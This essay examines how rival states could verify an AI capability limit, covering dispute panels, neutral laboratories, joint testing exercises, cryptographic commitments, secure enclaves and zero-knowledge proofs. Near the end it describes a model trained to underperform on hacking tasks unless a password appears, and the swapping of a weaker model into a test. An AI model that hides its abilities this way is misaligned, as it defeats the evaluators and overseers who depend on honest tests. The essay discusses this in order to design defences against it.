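If one state accused another of exceeding an agreed limit on an AI model, no existing court could hear the case automatically. The International Court of Justice needs both states' consent, and neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in general. States can consent in advance for one treaty, as the parties to the Genocide Convention did, which let Bosnia sue Serbia. The WTO hears complaints about trade, so it might consider an import ban imposed in response to a finding of violation, but not the finding itself. Its Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments.

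The agreement would therefore need its own panel, and the accused must not be able to prevent it from forming. At the WTO, the director-general can appoint the panel members if the two sides can't agree. An AI agreement could have each state name one member and let someone outside both governments choose the third from a list agreed in advance. It should also name a replacement, so that a vacancy doesn't stop a case the way one stopped petitions to the Ombudsperson.

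The panel would need clear rules about refusals, and they should differ for the two sides. If A won't show the panel some of its tasks, the panel should leave them out of the count, because A is the one claiming that B broke the agreement. If B refuses to let the panel test its model, the panel should warn it and may then infer that the test would have gone badly. That inference would be fair only if B could allow the test without giving up its weights, for example on its own computers with the panel's staff present. Even then, the refusal should add to A's evidence and not replace it. The cases of Canada's loans and Serbia's minutes suggest that judges who are allowed but not required to draw an inference will often decline to.

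The secrecy rules could follow the aircraft cases, with two levels of sensitivity and a list of approved readers. *Annex 29A* (India's Department of Commerce, 2025), part of an ordinary trade agreement with Britain, already bars a panel from disclosing confidential information in its report but lets it state conclusions drawn from that information. Afterwards each side must destroy the other's confidential information, return it or keep it confidential. For an AI test, destroying it would often be best, because that helps to keep the tasks usable. The panel could still publish how many of the 120 tasks it had read, how many it had rejected, and the score without the rejected tasks.

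Even if two rival powers would not accept a panel whose decision binds them, they might accept an official who reads the evidence, hears the accused and makes a recommendation, as the Ombudsperson does. A finding that the official considered unsupported could lapse after 60 days unless A defended it in writing to the other parties. A could keep accusing B, but third states would know that the official had examined the evidence and disagreed.

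## Cleared experts, neutral laboratories and observers in a dispute over an AI test

An official can't tell whether B's model solves A's 120 tasks just by reading them and hearing B's objections. Someone has to run the test, or at least watch it. A and B could choose among four arrangements. B's own cleared experts, who may inspect secret material but must not pass it on, could read the tasks under A's supervision. Experts acceptable to both governments could read them and report. Observers from B or from third states could watch A run the test again. A neutral laboratory could test the model with its own secret tasks. The OPCW has had rules on inspectors, observers and laboratories since 1997, and several of them would suit an AI test.

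### B's experts in A's reading room

B's engineers know the model best, so they are the most likely to notice what inflated its score, such as a hint in the instructions or a check that accepts half-finished work. They would also gain the most from remembering the tasks. After a week in the room, an engineer could probably describe the weaknesses in 20 or 30 tasks, and colleagues could then write similar ones and train the next model on them. A could bar anyone who trains models, as the WTO's reading rooms exclude a rival manufacturer's staff, but that would also keep out some of the people best able to find faults.

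A could also refuse clearances or visas to the specialists it fears most. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes such a veto less useful by settling names early. Under its *General Rules of Verification*, the OPCW's staff send every member state the names, nationalities and qualifications of proposed inspectors, and the state has about a month to accept or refuse each one. A state that refuses an inspector at that stage doesn't know which case that person would have worked on. A and B could exchange lists of experts every year in the same way.

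If B's experts find a fault, B can give third states a specific objection to weigh. If they find none, they have to report that the rival is right, which could end their careers, and they can't tell sceptical colleagues what convinced them. Their government may not publish the report. This arrangement can therefore persuade B's leaders in private, but other governments will learn little from B's silence. The agreement could require the experts to sign a short statement before they leave the room, giving the number of tasks they read and the number they dispute.

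### Experts acceptable to both sides

Outside experts have less use for the tasks and less to fear from reporting what they found, but choosing them is difficult. If each government can reject any name, either can prevent the panel from forming. A limited veto avoids this. For example, each government could strike up to four names from a list of 12, which would leave at least four people.

Even with a limited veto, both sides will strike specialists who have published strong views or worked for the other side's companies, and in a small field those may be the most experienced people. The four who remain may be tactful generalists who have never written a hacking task. The list should therefore include only people who have shown they can find planted faults in a practice test.

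A panel of this kind can report more than a yes or a no. Suppose its members all accept 108 of A's tasks as sound and disagree about the other 12, eight of which B's model solved. The model solved 60 of the 108 accepted tasks, or 55.6%, which is still over the 50% limit. Third states could see that the finding does not depend on the disputed tasks, even though they have read none of A's tasks.

The panel is most vulnerable after it reports, when a government can misquote members who have promised silence. In the Salisbury case, Sergei Lavrov described a confidential laboratory result to the press, and the OPCW's director-general answered him four days later. The experts should be allowed to publicly correct any government that misstates their conclusions. Panel members could also leak the test tasks, since one may later advise an AI company, but the risk is smaller than if B's own engineers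 saw the tasks.

### Observers and the blocking vote

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of cheating can ask the OPCW to search a site on the other's territory at short notice. This procedure, called a challenge inspection, is the treaty's strongest, and Gade (2013), an OPCW chief inspector for nearly a decade, called it the most significant part of the treaty. The accuser may send an observer, either its own national or one from a third member state, if the inspected state agrees. The inspected state should normally agree, and the inspectors record any refusal in their final report.

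In the AI case, the accuser, A, would host the observers because it runs the test. The observers could check that the hash of the model file matches the one A published, that the settings are those A announced, and that A counts the successes correctly. Ten attempts at each task would produce 1,200 records, too many to read in full, but an observer could pick 30 at random and replay them. If the observers see only settings and results, almost nothing would leak.

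A government that sent its own observer would probably believe that A ran the test honestly. It would still know little about whether the test was fair, because A could have rigged it beforehand. Suppose A wrote 240 tasks, tried B's model on all of them, and kept 120 that included an unusually large number the model had completed. Observers at the final run would see nothing wrong. To rule this out, A would have to fix its choice of tasks before first trying the model, and use cryptographic methods to prove that it had done so.

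A government can't easily stop a challenge inspection that another has requested. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 members, and a three-quarter majority must vote against the inspection to prevent it, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page. That means 31 votes, so abstentions help the accuser. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. The 15 members who voted against Russia's proposal for a joint investigation of the Salisbury poisoning would have supplied fewer than half the votes needed to stop a challenge inspection.

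Nevertheless, no member state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, ed., 2002), the proceedings of an expert workshop, shows that participants were already worried the procedure would lose credibility if nobody used it. In 2018 Britain could have demanded an inspection in Russia, but it invited the OPCW to collect samples in Salisbury instead.

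States have practical reasons not to request inspections. An accuser has to name a place, which reveals what its own spies have found, and searching a building that the accused has already cleaned out would strengthen the accused's denial. These reasons apply less to a watched rerun of an AI test, because B, the accused, can't remove evidence from a model file that A already holds. In an agreement with many members, B's request for a rerun could go ahead unless three-quarters of them objected. With only two members, nobody else could vote, so the right to a rerun would have to be automatic.

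### A neutral laboratory with its own tasks

The most persuasive evidence for most third states would be another party getting the same result. The OPCW arranges this for chemical samples through designated laboratories, which national governments or institutes run but which must qualify under common rules. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 states as of March 2026. China, Russia and the United States had two each, and Iran had one.

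To qualify, a laboratory needs outside accreditation and at least two A's and a B in its last three official tests. One laboratory prepares the test samples and another marks the results. OPCW rules give participants 15 days and require them to identify each chemical with at least two different techniques. Four laboratories were under suspension in March, and four, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, had a C or a D among their recent marks. The Chinese, Russian and Iranian laboratories received only A's in the 2023–2025 tests, while Britain's Porton Down and one American laboratory each had a B. These marks would make it hard for a Russian official to argue that the grading favours the West.

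The OPCW also checks the laboratories during real cases. According to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, from the American laboratory at Livermore, a designated laboratory receives three unmarked containers, which hold the real sample, a control of known content and a blank. If the laboratory reports a nerve agent in the blank, its equipment is probably contaminated. If it misses what is in the control, a negative result on the real sample means little. The OPCW doesn't disclose which laboratories work on a case, which protects them from pressure, according to its *Designated Laboratories* page. However, Lavrov named the Swiss laboratory within weeks of the Salisbury attack.

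An AI laboratory could receive B's model in the same way, along with a weak model well under the limit and a strong one known to be over it. If it placed either of the other two on the wrong side of the limit, its verdict on B's model wouldn't count. Disguising a model is harder than disguising a vial, because a model may output its maker's name when asked, and its file structure can identify it. A go-between could run all three through identical online services and remove the names from their answers, but experienced testers might still recognise a model's style.

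Splitting a sample is easier with an AI model than with physical evidence. In Salisbury, the OPCW obtained portions of the samples that the British authorities had taken, so that it could check Britain's analysis. Every copy of a model file is identical, which can be confirmed by comparing hashes, while two halves of a soil sample can differ. But B may refuse to hand over weights it has never published. The laboratory would then have to use B's computers, where B could read the tasks or substitute a weaker model.

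This arrangement keeps A's tasks secret, but the laboratory's new tasks may be harder or easier than A's. The laboratory can measure the difference with models that anyone can download. Suppose four of these models solve 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of A's tasks but only 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the laboratory's. The laboratory's tasks are then about ten percentage points harder. If B's model solves 47% of them, that result confirms A's figure of 56.7%, although 47% alone would seem to clear B. B would have to accept this adjustment before the test, because it would sound like an excuse afterwards.

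A neutral laboratory can also fail through lack of skill, since a poor scaffold produces a low score that clears a guilty state. Or it can come to depend on one side for money, or for access to the models it needs for its other work. The OPCW addressed this in Salisbury by using two laboratories for each kind of sample. That helps only if they work separately, because two laboratories that run the same faulty program will make the same mistake.

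### How far friendly laboratories agree

Government AI institutes have already tested the same model together. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from the American company Meta (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). On one, a set of school mathematics problems, their first scores differed by more than five percentage points. The three teams exchanged code and output logs, read the model's answers together, and found that their programs extracted the answers differently and set different limits on text length. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States.

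The second disagreement came from differences in method, not a mistake. On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the Americans' score was 82.7, Singapore's 77.5 and Britain's 73.3. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time on the wording of its instructions. Three friendly institutes with nothing at stake were therefore more than nine points apart on the same public questions. A and B are nearly 16 points apart, but they used different tasks and each has a strong interest in the result, so the gap proves very little about anyone's honesty. The exercise also suggests that exchanging code and logs is the quickest way to explain a gap, but A is reluctant to do so.

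A larger exercise in July 2025 covered agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists some 70 contributors from nine members of the network, none from the United States. The British and Australian institutes and the European Union's AI Office ran two open models on 40 difficult hacking tasks from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode, allowing ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. Then they changed one setting at a time.

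Most changes made little difference. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. The choice of task set mattered most. These results are fairly good news for A and B, since they suggest that two competent testers who share a set of tasks and a basic setup can get similar results. But both models were weak, and *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that a low token limit could hide the abilities of stronger models.

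Chance also affected the results. One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but failed them on others. The spread of the results narrowed over the first five attempts but not after that. The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the testers may have been responsible for some of the failures.

The institutes' published accounts also contradict each other. According to Seah and colleagues, the model labelled E got worse when the testers raised the temperature, the setting for how random its answers are, and the model labelled F did not. UK AISI reports the reverse. Somebody probably swapped the two letters, which does no harm in a research exercise, but in a dispute between A and B the accused state would keep citing the discrepancy.

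In the other half of the exercise, led by Singapore, AI models and people marked the same records of other models' behaviour. One marking model disagreed with the people in about 23% of cases and the other in 28%, usually because the model was too lenient. If an AI marker disagreed with people about cheating at the lower of these rates, it would do so on roughly 280 of the 1,200 records in the dispute over B's model. A neutral laboratory therefore needs people to read the records that decide the result.

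These exercises don't test independence very well. All three teams in the hacking tests used a version of Cybench that the American centre, CAISI, had written, so any error in it would have affected them all alike and they would still have agreed.

### The British and American assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AISI, published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two tests. ExploitBench, a public set from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, and a model has to turn each one into a working attack. The Last Ones, built by the UK AISI, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack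 path that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact percentages. The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot hadn't yet released the weights, and because of how it hosted the model, the institutes ran only a selection of their hacking tests. They switched off the American models' outer safety filters, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

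Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. That one success would breach a limit forbidding any model that can carry out such an attack, but Kimi K3 might still comply with a limit on the average number of steps. A neutral laboratory could easily get no successes in ten attempts of its own, and the accused state would present that as a refutation.

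Chinese officials have little reason to treat the British signature as independent support. The two institutes issued a joint assessment, both are government bodies, and their governments are close allies that share intelligence. In February 2026 NIST, CAISI's parent agency, wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network. Britain's part in the work would probably count for more with other European governments, and for much less in countries that already think Britain follows the United States.

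The public test gives Beijing a better reason to believe the result. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, after which any Chinese laboratory could run ExploitBench on them and compare scores. The British network isn't public, so outsiders have only the institutes' word for the 17 steps. The finding was also easy to accept because nobody accused China of anything. The low score did not help officials who wanted to raise the alarm, and Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, wrote that it challenged Washington's anxiety about Chinese AI. The same two institutes would be far less convincing if they announced that Kimi K3 was eight tasks over a limit.

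A second dispute that month shows how quickly such results become mixed up with other charges. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Moonshot denied it, and researchers complained that US officials had shown no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). China's commerce ministry said the charge had no factual or legal basis and promised countermeasures against any sanctions, according to The Insider's *Китайские власти пообещали ответные меры на угрозы США наказать разработчиков Kimi K3*.

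The Decoder then argued that the weak hacking scores supported the charge, because Anthropic's filters block hacking requests and a company copying its model would have had few hacking answers to learn from. That is a guess, since a company that trained its model honestly might also have neglected hacking. But a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that any access he grants foreign testers may produce evidence for a different accusation. An agreement should limit testers to reporting on the ability in dispute and bar both governments from using the results in trade cases.

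### Who could be the neutral tester

China doesn't belong to the network that ran the joint exercises, which would otherwise be the obvious place to look. In 2026 the members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to UK AISI (2026). Britain has coordinated the network since December 2025, when it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to stress measurement instead of safety, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network's first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), could give two rivals a common starting point for settings, though China wasn't part of the network that wrote it.

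Singapore's institute is probably the best candidate inside the network. It took part in the first exercise, led half of the third, and works in Mandarin as well as English. Singapore trades heavily with both powers, but it has close military ties with the United States, and its institute did not run the hacking tests in 2025. The EU's AI Office did run them (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), and it can legally demand access to models on the European market, but most EU states are American allies. Kenya's institute wrote test tasks and analysed records, but running a large model itself would be a much bigger job.

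Switzerland isn't in the network, though its chemical laboratory shows that a small state can earn a technical reputation that larger states rely on. The United Nations created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel's job is to summarise research, and it has no laboratory. China's research institutes have the specialists, but Lee and Hedlin found that they have no power to demand access to a company's best models.

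Computing power for the test itself is a relatively small obstacle. Ten attempts at 120 tasks, with 2.5 million tokens each, come to at most 3 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $3 per million, that costs $9,000. Trying 50 combinations of scaffold and settings would cost $450,000, about 3% of CAISI's reported annual budget of $15 million. These prices assume that somebody already runs the model as a service. A laboratory that has to run B's weights itself also needs specialised chips and engineers to operate them, which a newcomer would have to rent or borrow. Skilled people are harder to find than chips, because they can earn much more at the companies whose models they would be testing.

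*International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), proposes a permanent international organisation to certify whether each state regulates AI to an agreed standard, as other bodies do for aviation and shipping. It would judge a state's regulators and leave individual models to them, so no foreigner would need to read a secret test, but it also couldn't settle whether B's model solved 68 tasks or 49. Any such body would also meet resistance in Washington, where Kratsios has already warned against a drift toward global governance.

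A list of graded laboratories requires less of governments than a new organisation does, since each state keeps its own laboratory and the shared body only sets and marks the tests. The United States and China already accept this arrangement for nerve agents. An AI version could start with one laboratory in each country and two or three elsewhere, all taking the same practice test twice a year on models whose abilities the organisers know. If it copied the OPCW's rule of three good results in a row, the first laboratories would need at least a year to qualify, so A and B would have to begin before either had an accusation to make.

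## Showing that a secret test was run fairly without publishing it

A neutral laboratory that tests B's model on B's computers can't stop B from reading the tasks. A will not reveal its tasks, because B's next model could learn them, and B will not hand over its model's weights, which were very expensive to train. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this problem "mutual privacy" and argues that current arrangements protect the tester's secrets especially poorly. Testers usually send their tasks to the developer's online service and rely on a promise that the tasks won't be kept.

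If B's developer has published the model's weights, only A's test is secret, and some methods that need few resources already help a good deal. When the weights are secret too, A and B need special chips or advanced cryptography, which researchers have so far tried mostly on small models.

### Fixing the test before the run

Before it runs the test, A can publish a hash of it, the same kind of short fingerprint that identifies a model file. Nobody can work back from the hash to the tasks. But if A later shows someone the tasks, that person can compute the hash again, and it will match only if A has changed nothing. A would proceed as follows:

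1. A puts each task in its own file with its marking rule and publishes 120 separate hashes, so that it can later open one task without opening the others. It publishes another hash for the scaffold, the number of attempts and the other settings.
2. Before computing the hashes, A adds a long random string, known as a salt, to every file. Otherwise B could guess a short entry such as "ten attempts", compute the hash of its guess and compare.
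3. After the run, A publishes the list of tasks the model solved and a hash of the record of each attempt. It does this before B asks to see any of them, so that A can't tidy up the records B wants.
4. When A opens a task, it hands over the file with its salt, and B checks the hash.

Anthropic already uses hashes this way for security flaws that its models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 its public ledger held 7,349 hashes, one for each finding. Anthropic reveals the details only after the software's maintainers have had time to respond. The ledger dates each entry, but the dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash, so they are poor evidence of when Anthropic knew about a flaw. A should send its hashes to B and to several third states on the same day, so that nobody has to rely on A for the date.

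A should have to report the result of every test whose hash it has published, just as Anthropic keeps withdrawn entries visible in its ledger and marks them as withdrawn. Otherwise, A could publish hashes for ten different tests, run them all and announce only the highest score. A model whose true rate is exactly 50% would reach 68 on at least one of the ten about 58% of the time, compared with one time in twelve on a single test.

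Hashes don't stop A from choosing its tasks by first trying them on a model that B has already released. The best protection is for A to publish the hashes before B releases the model. In return, B should publish the hash of its model before it learns anything about the tasks.

A can also use hashes to stop markers from changing their scores after learning whose answers they marked. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) had seven AI models mark other models' answers to 58 questions, first without and then with the name of the model that wrote each answer, and some marks changed. The evidence is thin, because on the 29 subjective questions only two of the 18 pairings of marker and author changed by a statistically significant amount, and about one would be expected to by chance. Their remedy is still sensible. The marker publishes a salted hash of its score, learns whose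 answer it was, and then reveals the score. In A's test, the people who decide whether a model cheated could commit to their decisions in the same way before learning which model it was.

### Opening tasks that B picks

Next, B names some task numbers and A opens those tasks. B doesn't know which task each number refers to, and A can't swap a bad task for a better one because the hash would no longer match. Suppose 12 of the 120 tasks are flawed, for example because the instructions give away part of the answer, and B picks 20 at random. The chance that the first opened task is sound is 108/120, the chance that the second is also sound is 107/119, and so on for 20 tasks. Multiplying these gives about a 10% chance that B sees no flawed task.

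Chance that none of the flawed tasks appears among those opened, out of 120:

| Tasks opened | 4 flawed | 8 flawed | 12 flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 49% | 33% |
| 20 | 48% | 22% | 10% |
| 30 | 31% | 9% | 3% |
| 40 | 19% | 3% | 1% |

Finding no flaws in a sample of 20 tasks is therefore fairly good evidence against there being 12 flawed tasks, but weak evidence against there being four. The finding depends on eight tasks, and if eight were flawed, a sample of 20 would include none of them more than a fifth of the time.

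B can do better by sampling only from the 68 tasks its model solved, since any flaw that inflated the score must be in one of those. If eight of the 68 are flawed, a random sample of 20 will miss all of them only about 5% of the time. The sample would include two or three flawed tasks on average, so the agreement might require A to open another 20 if B finds two. A could reasonably ask to open some of the failed tasks too. A neutral expert would still have to decide whether a task is flawed.

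A would have to replace the 20 opened tasks, a modest price for letting B examine nearly a third of the solved ones.

### Publishing the test once it is retired

When A retires the test, it can publish all the tasks with their salts, and anyone can compute the hashes and compare them with the ones A published before the run. The comparison would reveal any task A had changed to hide a mistake. If A can't produce the task and salt behind a hash, even because it says it lost the files, the agreement should remove that task from the score. The agreement should also state what happens to sanctions if the corrected score is under the limit.

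Tasks built on real software flaws may have to stay secret for a long time. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the people who maintain the software and knew of repairs to only 629, about one in eight. If A's tasks used flaws like these, A would have a good excuse for leaving most of the test unpublished for years.

### Running the test inside secure hardware

The methods so far assume that A can run the model. If B won't release the weights, the model and the tasks have to be loaded onto a machine that neither side can inspect. Some processors offer an enclave, a protected area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Each chip uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign a hash of the software it is running. Anyone can then check that a genuine chip is running the agreed program.

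Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a version of this on Amazon's cloud in *Attestable Audits* (2025). The auditor loaded an encrypted test into the enclave, the developer loaded an encrypted model, and the chip signed a statement linking the hashes of both to the result. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and the enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs AI models. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against 202 tokens a second and $0.12 for a less compressed copy on an unprotected GPU. A's ten attempts at every task, up to 3 billion tokens in all, could take one such machine 52 years. The compressed model also scored lower on a general knowledge test, 51.4% against 58.9%, which would suit B.

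GPUs with enclaves have removed most of this delay. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test of its own model in which neither side saw the other's secrets. According to Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, until then either the testers had to hand over their prompts or the developer had to hand over its weights. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the British institute, described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, used an open model and a public dataset, so nobody had a real secret at stake.

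The model in the Google test was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model that ran on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU. The Singapore institute and AVERI, an American non-profit that audits AI, each tested it with prompts that Google had not seen, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The technical report, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, sets out the general procedure:

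1. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the machine off, but no other advantage.
2. Both sides ask the chip for its signed hash and check that the software is what they agreed.
3. Each side sends its secret files and its programs to the enclave through an encrypted connection.
4. Each side reviews the other's programs. It may black out parts of its own, but the blacked-out parts may use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
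5. The enclave runs the test only after both have approved it, and it releases the result to whichever side they agreed on.

The report cites a speed loss of less than 5% from earlier work by NVIDIA. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing did.

Google and its partners didn't achieve everything in this plan. Gemini relies on Google's own software, and rewriting that software with public components would have been too much work, so AVERI accepted code that nobody outside Google had fully inspected. Google's service also signed and verified the statement about what the enclave was running. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system to confirm that it matched its published source. Google owned the model, the cloud and the service that verified both. A non-profit testing a cooperative company can accept that arrangement, but a government accused of cheating would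 not.

The approach also assumes that the chip maker is honest and won't work with the cloud company against a user. Intel and NVIDIA, both American companies, made the chips in the Google test. If the United States were A, B would have reason to fear that Washington could compel the two companies to help. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that each side can rely on the chip it trusts. This makes the score harder to fake, but it also makes the secrets easier to steal, because a break-in at any one machine exposes both the model and the tasks.

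Model size is another obstacle. Trask and colleagues write that the largest models are growing beyond trillions of weights and will need many linked GPUs, a setup they have not yet tried. They also tested only prompts and answers. A hacking test would require the practice computers that the model attacks to be inside the protected area too. NIST, the parent agency of the American testing centre, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data, so the United States may have practical experience of the method before any agreement exists.

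### Proving the score mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that a certain model solved 68 of 120 tasks, with the model and the tasks identified only by their fingerprints. The prover turns each step of the model's calculation into equations and produces a short file showing that there are secret numbers that satisfy all of them. Anyone can check the file on an ordinary computer without trusting a chip maker.

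Whoever makes the proof has to run the model on the tasks, so they must know both. If B has published its model's weights, A can make the proof and show third states that the score it reports is correct without revealing a task. If the weights are secret, B has to make the proof and will see the tasks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) presents a scheme for this second case. The developer commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses the tasks, and the developer proves the score. Because the developer commits first, it can't train on the tasks before the test, but the tasks are no longer secret afterwards. To hide both the model and the tasks, A and B would have to combine the proof with something like an enclave.

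Proofs are improving quickly, though the published timings cover different hardware and text lengths:

- *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports about 104 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, on just 16 tokens with an ordinary processor. Models of this size already strain a computer's memory, which Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, reduces by proving each layer of the model separately and linking the proofs with hashes.
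- An older system, zkLLM, needs 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The same paper offers a shortcut in which the prover publishes a hash of the whole calculation and then opens a random path through it. That takes milliseconds, but it depends on assumptions about how models behave as well as on cryptography.
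- Liang and colleagues report 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and 512 tokens of text. Their figure covers only the main operations.
- *Sable* (2026) reaches 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight and token for a model with 32 billion weights, or roughly 0.015 to 0.024 seconds per token on one GPU. Its proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, so they could give away parts of the tasks.

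At *Sable*'s speed, proving all 3 billion tokens would take one GPU about 1.5 to 2.25 years, or 100 GPUs about a week. If the agreement counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, A needs to prove only one successful attempt for each of the 68 solved tasks. At up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, that is at most 170 million tokens, or 30 to 47 days on one GPU. These estimates are rough, because each token takes more computation to prove in a long text. A model with a trillion weights would also take about 30 times as long, but a government could afford that.

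Two other problems are harder to solve with money. Most of these systems prove a calculation on a copy of the model that uses whole numbers, while developers run their models with rounded decimals. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, warns that the two versions can diverge on long texts, so a valid proof might give a slightly wrong score. His system instead proves randomly chosen pieces of the calculation as the developer actually runs it. But with the default settings, a cheat could replace almost half of the words the model produces and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song works alone, and his main demonstration used 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

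The other problem arises only in tasks where the model uses tools. The proof covers what the model wrote, given what it read. In a hacking test, much of what the model reads comes from the computer it is attacking, and Song expressly does not guarantee that such outside information is true. A could invent a target that any command would compromise, and the proof would still be valid. To prevent this, A's hashes would have to cover the target's software, so that B could rerun it for the tasks A opens.

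### What a verified score leaves open

These methods let a tester show that the declared test ran on the declared model, but someone still has to read the tasks to check that they measure the forbidden capability. If the agreement forbids models that can break into well-defended networks, and A's tasks only ask for passwords left in unlocked files, a signed and proven score of 68 doesn't show whether the model violates the agreement.

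They also can't show that the declared model is the one B uses. B could submit last year's model to the enclave and keep a stronger one for its intelligence service. Schnabl and colleagues offer a partial answer, in which the chip can sign a statement telling a developer's customers that the model answering them is the one that took the test. This would protect B's ordinary customers, but a secret model on a government's own computers has no customers to ask for the statement. A would probably learn of it only from an informant or an intercepted message, which is again evidence it can't show.

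B could submit the right model but train it beforehand to fail hacking tasks unless the instructions contain a password. The hash would match and the enclave would work as designed, but the model would score low. Further training can sometimes bring out an ability hidden this way, so the agreement should allow A to train the model inside the enclave before the test.

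## Persuading other governments with part of the evidence

Secure chips and mathematical proofs might convince B's engineers that A ran the test it declared, but the governments that have to vote on sanctions will mostly judge the finding by what A chooses to tell them. Past accusers have made very different choices. In 1993 the IAEA showed its whole board secret satellite pictures of North Korea. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking a missile treaty, but did not publicly name the missile for more than three years. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test and gave a date, then released a few seismic details eleven days later.

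### North Korea's plutonium, 1992–93

North Korea's safeguards agreement, which allows the IAEA to inspect its nuclear sites, took effect in April 1992. The next month North Korea declared that in 1990 it had separated a small quantity of plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, in a single operation at its Nyongbyon nuclear centre. IAEA inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and by July the results no longer matched the declaration.

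Separating plutonium from used reactor fuel leaves waste, and the isotopes in the two should match if both came from the same fuel. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993) that North Korea's plutonium and waste were "like two gloves which don't match". The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. The samples also suggested that it had separated plutonium several times, not once. They could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or to the kilograms needed for a bomb.

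The agency had gathered this evidence itself, on North Korea's premises and with its permission. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the American laboratory PNNL, a former inspector recalled that the North Koreans readily agreed to the sampling because they didn't know how much it could reveal.

The satellite pictures came from American intelligence. North Korea had let two IAEA officials into a building it described as a one-storey military store. Pictures taken during construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed workers covering a second site with earth and planting trees on it. The second site's layout resembled that of a waste store near Baghdad that inspectors already knew. The officials had also visited another suspected site, found nothing nuclear there and dropped it, which suggests the agency was checking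 its leads and not just repeating them.

On 9 February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection of the two waste sites and attached a list of the inconsistencies. North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the request relied on information from a third party. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency answered that its own samples had raised the doubts, so it could not ignore what it knew about the sites.

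The Board then met in closed session, where IAEA experts explained the sample results and showed members the pictures. The former inspector said that the Board had never before received such a presentation about one state. On 25 February the Board declared access to the sites "essential and urgent" without a vote, although China, Libya and Syria were members.

North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its four-page statement accused the United States of fabricating the intelligence and never mentioned the samples. North Korea could call an enemy's photographs fake much more easily than it could explain away samples it had handed over itself.

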